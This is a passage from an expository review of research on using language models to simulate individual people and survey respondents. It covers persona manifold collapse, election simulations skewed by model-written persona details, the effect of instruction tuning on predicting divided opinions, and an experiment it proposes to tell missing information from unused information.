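A simulation can resemble the person more than it resembles the generic model. When Park and colleagues applied the five tests to their own participants, simulations built from people's self-reports agreed with those people on 70 to 73% of answers, more than they agreed with the base model. A simulation built from a persona description did worse. It agreed with the demographics-only simulation on 75% of answers, and Park and colleagues describe it as strongly stereotyped.

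### When more description makes a simulation worse

If models stereotype because they know too little, a richer description should help. Two studies found that it can do the opposite.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background, in that order. At each stage, they had models answer questions in character and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. As the descriptions became more specific, the average distance between the personas fell by 59% in one large Qwen model and by 55% in a Llama model. The researchers had expected the distance to grow, and they call this result *persona manifold collapse*.

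The researchers also had models play potential customers and predict whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement, then averaged the predictions. These were right 61.8% of the time when the personas had only an age and gender, 52.7% with detailed customer profiles generated by GPT-5.2, and 50.7% with profiles defined by experts, which is barely better than chance. Length didn't cause the drop, because expanding a persona to more than 2,000 tokens without adding new attributes didn't consistently lower the scores.

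I don't think this shows that detailed records make worse digital twins. The task was to predict how a crowd would react, and the detailed personas described a company's ideal customers. Many people who react to an airline's posts are nothing like its ideal customer, so agents of various ages and genders may represent them better. Also, two personas' activations can move closer together because the model has lost a real difference between them or because it has dropped a false one, so the distance between activations doesn't measure accuracy.

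The researchers also checked whether groups that disagree in real life disagree in simulations. The correlations were very low, from −0.37 to 0.30, but they may understate how well the simulations did because the researchers had chosen pairs of groups with especially large real disagreements. When all the real differences are large, they vary little from pair to pair, so even a fairly good simulation could get a low correlation.

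The other study, *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), concerns who writes a persona's details. The researchers began with census data on age, sex, race and state. They had six open models add facts such as income and occupation, then politics and leisure interests, and finally free-form descriptions of the imaginary people. They produced about a million personas and used them to simulate American elections.

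The simulated votes were closest to the real ones when the personas contained only census data. The more of each persona the models had written, the further the results moved to the left. In one simulation with Llama 3.1 70B that used personas with free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state in 2024. The simulated voters also came to prefer environmentally friendly cars, the humanities, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*, although Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare with those choices.

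The cause is easy to see in information theory. If *X* is the census data, *Z* is a description that a model wrote from *X* alone, and *Y* is the real person's answer, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A model that sees only a woman's age, sex, race and state can't discover her hobbies. It can only make up plausible ones, and the simulation then treats its guesses as facts. A real survey answer comes from the person, so it can reveal something that her demographic data don't.

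This is why detailed personas can do badly even though real records help. In the 19 studies, real answers raised the correlation only from 0.145 to 0.197, either because the added facts had little to do with the new questions or because the model used them badly. In Park and colleagues' study, using interviews instead of demographic facts raised accuracy by about nine points. The added facts in both cases were true, which gives them an advantage over an invented biography.

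### Training to be a helpful assistant

A base model learns to predict all kinds of text, including rants, conspiracy theories and bad jokes. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. This stage, called *instruction tuning*, could make it harder for the model to sound like someone who is rude, misinformed or selfish.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect less variety. Researchers often measure how far one probability distribution, *q*, is from another, *p*, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

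$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the first stage of training, *p* is human text and *q* is the model. The penalty is very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people often write, so the model learns to give some probability to everything people often write. Later training with rewards in effect reverses *p* and *q*. It penalises the model for producing low-reward answers, but only slightly for never producing some of the good ones, so the model can score well by repeating one good answer.

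Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested this on groups of people. They combined 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, on subjects ranging from moral dilemmas to personality. A model had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. The score compares its error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from the model's prediction to the human answers}}{\text{distance from a uniform guess to the human answers}}\right)$$

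If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a uniform guess is off by 20 points. A prediction of 58% yes is off by 12 and scores 40. So does a prediction of 82%, which errs in the other direction. (The real calculation divides by the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split.)

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, closing about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the human answers. Ten models did worse than the uniform guess. Longer reasoning barely helped, and Claude's score fell slightly when it could reason before answering. Newer models may do better.

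Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divisive questions. Tuning began to hurt at about 0.8 on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24.

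Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly raised the score by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered it by 1.7 points by making their predictions less varied, for a net gain. They read the base models' probabilities from the first token of the answer but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. This was reasonable, since tuned models did better that way, but some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the method.

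The models also did very badly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, often worse than a uniform guess. The results only partly support the idea that a well-behaved assistant is bad at playing unpleasant people. The models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with good behaviour, and GPT-4.1 did unusually well on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism.

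Other evidence suggests that tuning makes an existing problem worse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found persona manifold collapse in base models, but it was stronger in tuned models, rising from roughly 35% to 59% in the Qwen model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that tuning often made models react more strongly to a persona, and that the more reactive version usually predicted survey answers less accurately.

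Most of that damage was overconfidence, which a single adjustment could remove. Dividing a model's log odds by a number above 1 makes all its predictions less extreme, so that 90% might become 75%. But the adjustment can't change which of two groups the model predicts is more likely to say yes. Tuned models got this order right for only 57 to 70% of group differences, while two halves of the human sample agreed on 95%. Base models were no better, at 54 to 70%, so the errors can't have come from assistant training.

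### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Missing information can't explain some of the errors. A short record wouldn't cause a model to overstate the difference between two parties, express more trust in hiring algorithms than people do, or show knowledge of every hidden fee in a marketplace. These errors come from the model's original training data or from instruction tuning. The base models' trouble with the order of groups suggests that at least that error comes from the original data. The sources of the others are less clear, because Peng and colleagues found them in twins that ran on GPT-4.1, which had already had assistant training.

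The evidence also shows that missing and unused information both play a part, though nobody knows how much each contributes. Adding a second source of facts improved the same model's predictions, and a statistical method made better predictions from the same records. On the new studies, the twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, and the predictions of statistical methods about 0.3. In Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers had a correlation of about 0.6 with their later ones, once the average answer to each question was removed. These figures come from different questions and methods, so they are only a rough guide. The gap between 0.2 and 0.3 reflects information that the models had and didn't use. The information needed to get above 0.3 could be missing from the records, or present in a form that no method has yet found.

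The lack of variety is the hardest symptom to explain. A model's answers may be too similar because it has little information, because it doesn't use most of what it has, or because training has narrowed its range. Stereotyping can also have more than one cause. A twin that relies mainly on age and party may be failing to use a hundred other answers that reveal more about the person, or those answers may be irrelevant to the question.

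### Telling missing information from unused information

An experiment could separate the two by changing what is in the record and how easy it is to find. Researchers would interview a few hundred people and later ask them new questions. They would also ask each person for one fact that bears on a new question but doesn't state the answer. For a question about hiring by algorithm, this might be "A computer turned down my last job application within a minute." A model would then predict each person's answer from four versions of the record:

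- the original record
- the original record, with the most relevant passages copied to the end
- the record with the new fact somewhere in the middle
- the record with the new fact at the end, next to the question

Someone who doesn't know the person's answer would have to choose the relevant passages, since otherwise the choice itself could give the answer away.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
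| Copying old passages to the end improves predictions | The record contained information that the model hadn't used |
| The new fact helps equally in both places | The record lacked information, and the model can use it once it is there |
| The new fact helps only at the end | The model has trouble finding or weighing facts in a long record |
| The new fact helps human readers but not the model | The model doesn't see why the fact matters |

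The human readers would work from the same four versions. If the new fact didn't help them either, it was probably a poor choice, and the result would not be evidence about the model. The participants would also answer the new questions twice, which would show how stable their answers are.

The experiment would need only about 470 people, with one question each, to detect a five-point improvement in accuracy with 80% power, if changing the record switched 15% of the model's answers between right and wrong. Running a base model and its tuned version on the same records, and reading their answers in the same way, would also show whether assistant training makes a model worse at using the information in a record.
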